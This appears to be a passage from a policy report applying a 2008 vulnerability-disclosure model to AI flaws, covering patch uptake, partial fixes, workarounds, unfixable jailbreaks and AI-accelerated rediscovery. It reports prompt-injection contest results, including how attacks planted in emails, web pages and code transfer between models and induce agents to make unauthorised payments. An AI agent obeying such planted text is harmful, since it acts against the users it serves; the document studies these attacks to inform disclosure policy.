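The basic 2008 model has one vendor, a patch that ends the harm on the day it is released, and attackers who cause all the harm. Arora and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in Theorems 4 to 7 and an appendix, but they had ordinary software in mind. The applications to AI flaws below are new inferences unless a source is named. The calculations are also new, and most reuse the curves from the worked example.

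### Patches that reach users late or never

Theorem 4 covers users who are slow to install a patch. Publication endangers everyone who doesn't have the patch yet, so the coordinator should allow a longer protected period when installation is slow. Landolt and colleagues use a security firm's estimate that the average repair in the software sector takes 63 days, and they assume that users install a patch at a steady rate over that time. At that rate, if a patch comes out on day 30, 24% of users have it by day 45 and 95% by day 90.

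Installation can be slower still. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in vulnerability research, cites evidence that a patch can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. Even with automatic updates, patches in one study took 27 days to reach half of the vulnerable machines, compared with 41 days for manual updates.

An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers mostly avoids this delay. Arora and colleagues describe a similar case in ordinary software. Microsoft could repair its .NET Passport login service centrally, without users installing anything. In such cases, Theorem 4 gives no reason to extend the deadline. But a central fix reaches only people who use the repaired version. Longpre and colleagues note that Anthropic offers its Claude models in several versions and modes, through its website, its programming interface and other companies'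 products. Developers need to know which of these a flaw report concerns.

When anyone can download a model's weights, by contrast, the developer can release a corrected version but can't replace the copies people already have. Delaying disclosure protects only the people who update in the meantime, even though Theorem 4 seems to call for a very long deadline in this case. If 40% of users switch to the new version in the first month and nobody does after that, another month of secrecy postpones the danger to the other 60% without reducing their number.

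### What counts as a fix

In Theorem 5, the vendor chooses the quality of its patch, which affects how many users install it. A longer protected period can lead to a worse patch. The extra time makes a good patch less expensive to develop, but it also means fewer attacks on users who don't install the patch, so the vendor has less reason to make one that users want to install.

Users of a hosted model don't choose whether to install a fix, so a bad fix doesn't reduce uptake. The danger is that the fix doesn't work. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) points out that a developer can block one malicious prompt while paraphrases of it still work. Later training can also undo an earlier repair.

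Majumdar and Chavan prove that repeated testing and repair will eventually stop every attack if the number of possible attacks is finite, testers always have some chance of finding each one that remains, every repair works, and no later change undoes a repair. If there are N attacks and testers have at least a probability ε of finding each remaining one in a round, the expected number of rounds is at most N/ε. With 1,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, about 990 rounds are enough to be 95% sure that none remain. If new features keep adding possible attacks, each attack still gets fixed eventually, but there may never be a time when all of them are fixed.

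The 2008 model assumes that users' losses stop on the patch date τ. This is a problem for AI flaws, because a partial fix may be the normal result. Incomplete fixes also occur in ordinary software, where one study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that about 7% of 4,080 security fixes did not fully remove the vulnerability. For an AI flaw, a coordinator could still define τ as the day when an attack's success rate falls below an agreed threshold, which Majumdar and Chavan's framework allows. The coordinator would have to test variants of the reported prompt, and test again after each update.

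The lack of a clear end date may help explain why nobody seems to have published measurements of how long AI developers take to fix flaws. Piao and colleagues cite one case in which researchers reported an attack on several commercial language models, and most of the providers had not fixed it by the time of publication. There are good data for ordinary software. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerabilities and reports them to vendors, gives vendors 120 days, and Lbath and colleagues found that the median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Without similar figures for AI flaws, nobody can estimate the patch cost C(τ).

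### Workarounds

Publishing a vulnerability directly helps users who can then protect themselves, so workarounds favour a shorter protected period (Theorem 6). But workarounds can raise the total cost when only some users can apply them, because the vendor then has less reason to hurry and the other users wait longer for a fix (Theorem 7).

In the worked example, if the coordinator publishes at once and half of the users can protect themselves completely with a workaround, the vendor patches on day 33 instead of day 26. Users without the workaround are worse off, but the total cost falls from about 20,800 to 17,200.

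Workarounds can raise the total cost if the vendor reacts to them more strongly. Suppose each day of delay saves the vendor a constant 100, with user losses and λ as before. Without workarounds, the vendor patches on day 20 and users lose 10,000. If half of the users have a workaround, the vendor waits until day 40 and the other half lose 20,000. User losses rise by 10,000 while the vendor saves another 2,000, so the total cost rises by 8,000.

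Only some users of AI systems can protect themselves from a flaw. A company that builds a product on someone else's model can filter what goes in and out, or stop the model from using certain tools. Someone chatting with the same model on the developer's website can do little except stop using it. Developers probably take complaints from large business customers most seriously, so if those customers can protect themselves, a developer may feel much less pressure to fix the flaw for everyone else.

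A coordinator could reduce this problem by warning companies privately before it publishes. But each additional company that knows about the flaw could leak it, and the 2008 model has no stage between secrecy and full publication.

### Flaws that several developers share

With a transferable flaw, the coordinator has to weigh the interests of one company's users against those of another's. Suppose one developer fixes a shared flaw on day 20 and another fixes it on day 50. With the worked example's curves, the second developer's users have an expected loss of about 23,700 if the coordinator publishes on day 20, and about 3,500 if it waits until day 50. Publishing on day 20 would be better for them only if it made their developer finish the fix by about day 30.

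How often flaws transfer depends on the target model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in which 464 people tried to manipulate AI agents through text planted in emails, web pages and code. The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models, and the share that worked ranged from 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% on Qwen3 VL 235B.

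Transfer depended heavily on which model an attack came from. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model in the contest, worked 44–81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks taken from Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Contestants could adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have inflated the rates. Still, a flaw in a well-defended model may be the riskiest kind to publish when only that model has been fixed, since weaker models are likely to share it.

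*APort Vault* (2026) found much less transfer in a test of AI agents that make payments. It replayed 2,809 attacks on 14 models, leaving aside a setting in which the agents' instructions told them to comply. Only 83 caused an unauthorised payment on any model. Of those, 43 worked on a single model and none on more than five. The two tests are hard to compare directly, because Dziemian and colleagues reran only attacks that had already succeeded somewhere. *APort Vault* also counted completed payments, and found that models' tendency to request a forbidden payment transferred far more readily.

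A coordinator therefore can't assume that a flaw does or doesn't affect other developers' models. It would have to test each reported flaw on those models before setting a disclosure date. At present, the other developers may not hear of a flaw, because whoever receives a report rarely passes it on.

If a flaw doesn't transfer to another model, a company can avoid it by switching to that model. *APort Vault* concludes that switching would probably stop a known attack but give no general protection.

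### Flaws that nobody fixes

An appendix to the 2008 paper deals with vendors that may never patch. If a vendor wouldn't patch even under instant disclosure, no later deadline will change that, and publication mainly helps attackers. Secrecy can then be the best policy, especially if the product will soon be replaced and the vulnerability may disappear before anyone else finds it.

Some AI vendors put certain flaws in this category. Seven of the vendors that Piao and colleagues studied exclude some reports because they consider the behaviour expected. OpenAI says in its policy that some problems "cannot be fixed directly," and Google says in its own that fully preventing jailbreaks may be infeasible.

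Suppose a model has an unfixable flaw and its developer will retire it in 90 days. If attackers are equally likely to find the flaw on any of the next 300 days, the expected loss is about 20,000 under secrecy and about 200,000 under immediate publication. If they are sure to find it within 30 days, the expected loss under secrecy rises to about 142,000. Secrecy is still better, but by much less, and a warning that let even a third of users protect themselves would make publication the better choice.

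A flaw in an AI model may persist in its successor, so developers' frequent replacement of models is a weaker reason for secrecy than it seems. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) found that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses, including successive models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet. In tests by Dziemian and colleagues, 45% of the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Despite this large improvement, a coordinator that kept quiet until the old model retired would still have left users of the new one exposed to some of the same attacks. Downloaded models also have no retirement date.

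### Harm without an attacker

Some AI flaws do damage without anyone exploiting them. A biased hiring tool harms applicants from its first day, whether or not its bias is public. Rediscovery and the deadline T don't matter in such a case, because users' losses depend only on how long the developer takes to fix the tool.

Suppose the bias costs applicants 200 a day, with the same cost of fixing as before and a λ of 0.1. The developer fixes it on day 74 whatever the deadline, while the best date for society is day 20. Publication can still help by damaging the developer's reputation. If that damage raised λ to 0.2 from the start, the developer would fix the bias on day 50. Employers could also stop using the tool once they heard about the bias.

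Since secrecy keeps nothing useful from attackers here, there is no reason under the model to delay publication, except to check that the report is correct. This applies to a large part of what the AI proposals cover. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 320 public AI incidents and found that most concerned content safety, while vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities. However, users cause some content problems deliberately, for example by seeking dangerous instructions, and secrecy may still be useful for those.

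### How soon attackers find the flaw themselves

Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover 5.7% of secretly held vulnerabilities within a year. At that rate, the chance of rediscovery within 47 days is below 1%, compared with 16% in the worked example.

Landolt and colleagues expect AI to make rediscovery much faster. They start from the model in Canann's *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2019), in which disclosure can be the best policy only if hackers can easily search for unknown vulnerabilities. As AI makes searching almost effortless, hackers attack whether or not a flaw is disclosed, so the disclosure deadline matters little, as in the example with 30-day rediscovery.

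They therefore model when an AI company should release a new model that is good at finding vulnerabilities in ordinary software. Their game isn't about flaws in the AI model itself. The company can release the model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks before attackers get it. Defenders have to find a vulnerability, write a patch, test it and ship it. Attackers only have to find it and build an exploit, or work backwards from the patch. Each side attempts one step a week, and its AI model determines its chance of success.

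Defenders benefit from getting a better model before attackers do. If both sides have Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is strong at this work, attackers need about 7 weeks on average to build an exploit for a single vulnerability, and defenders need about 10 to ship a patch. If defenders have Mythos Preview but attackers have only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, attackers need nearly 12 weeks. Giving both sides a better model speeds up both, but attackers still finish first on average. These averages are calculated from the paper's estimated rates.

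Landolt and colleagues found that giving defenders early access was the company's best choice in 80–95% of simulated cases, depending on which model was replacing which. For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with two vulnerabilities, the best head start was 24 weeks, which cut the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with a public release.

The direction of this result is more believable than the 168 days. With one vulnerability instead of two, the typical window is 12 weeks. The window also depends on what delay costs the company, for which there were no public data. The chances of success came from a panel of five simulated experts, all run on the same language model, GPT-5.1. The 80–95% range therefore reflects how much the five disagreed and would not account for any error they shared.

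The game also assumes that one company controls when attackers get better AI. According to Lbath and colleagues, the downloadable model GLM 5.3 came out four months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview and built working exploits in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. A 168-day head start would have lasted over a month longer than the advantage it was meant to protect.

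Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology firms that couldn't get access. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of vulnerabilities and fixed reported ones as fast as before. The share of vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

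This is encouraging, but the number of exploited vulnerabilities didn't change, so more than doubling the disclosures was enough by itself to cut the exploited share by over half. Mosk's results show that the extra disclosures didn't bring extra attacks, but not that attacks fell, as Landolt and colleagues predict.

Evidence that rediscovery has become faster in ordinary software is still mostly anecdotal. Lbath and colleagues describe a case from October 2026 in which three parties reported the same flaw in the programming language PHP within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed secrecy period ended. But the researchers found no noticeable change in the time from disclosure to attack, and couldn't tell whether this was because defenders were keeping up or because attackers weren't yet using AI widely.

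There is even less evidence on how often people rediscover flaws in AI systems. Dziemian and colleagues identified five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several models and tasks. Each of four families came entirely from a single contestant, while nine people contributed to the fifth. This is only weak evidence that rediscovery is uncommon, because the contest lasted just three weeks and the attacks were grouped by similar wording, which would have missed people who found the same weakness but described it differently.
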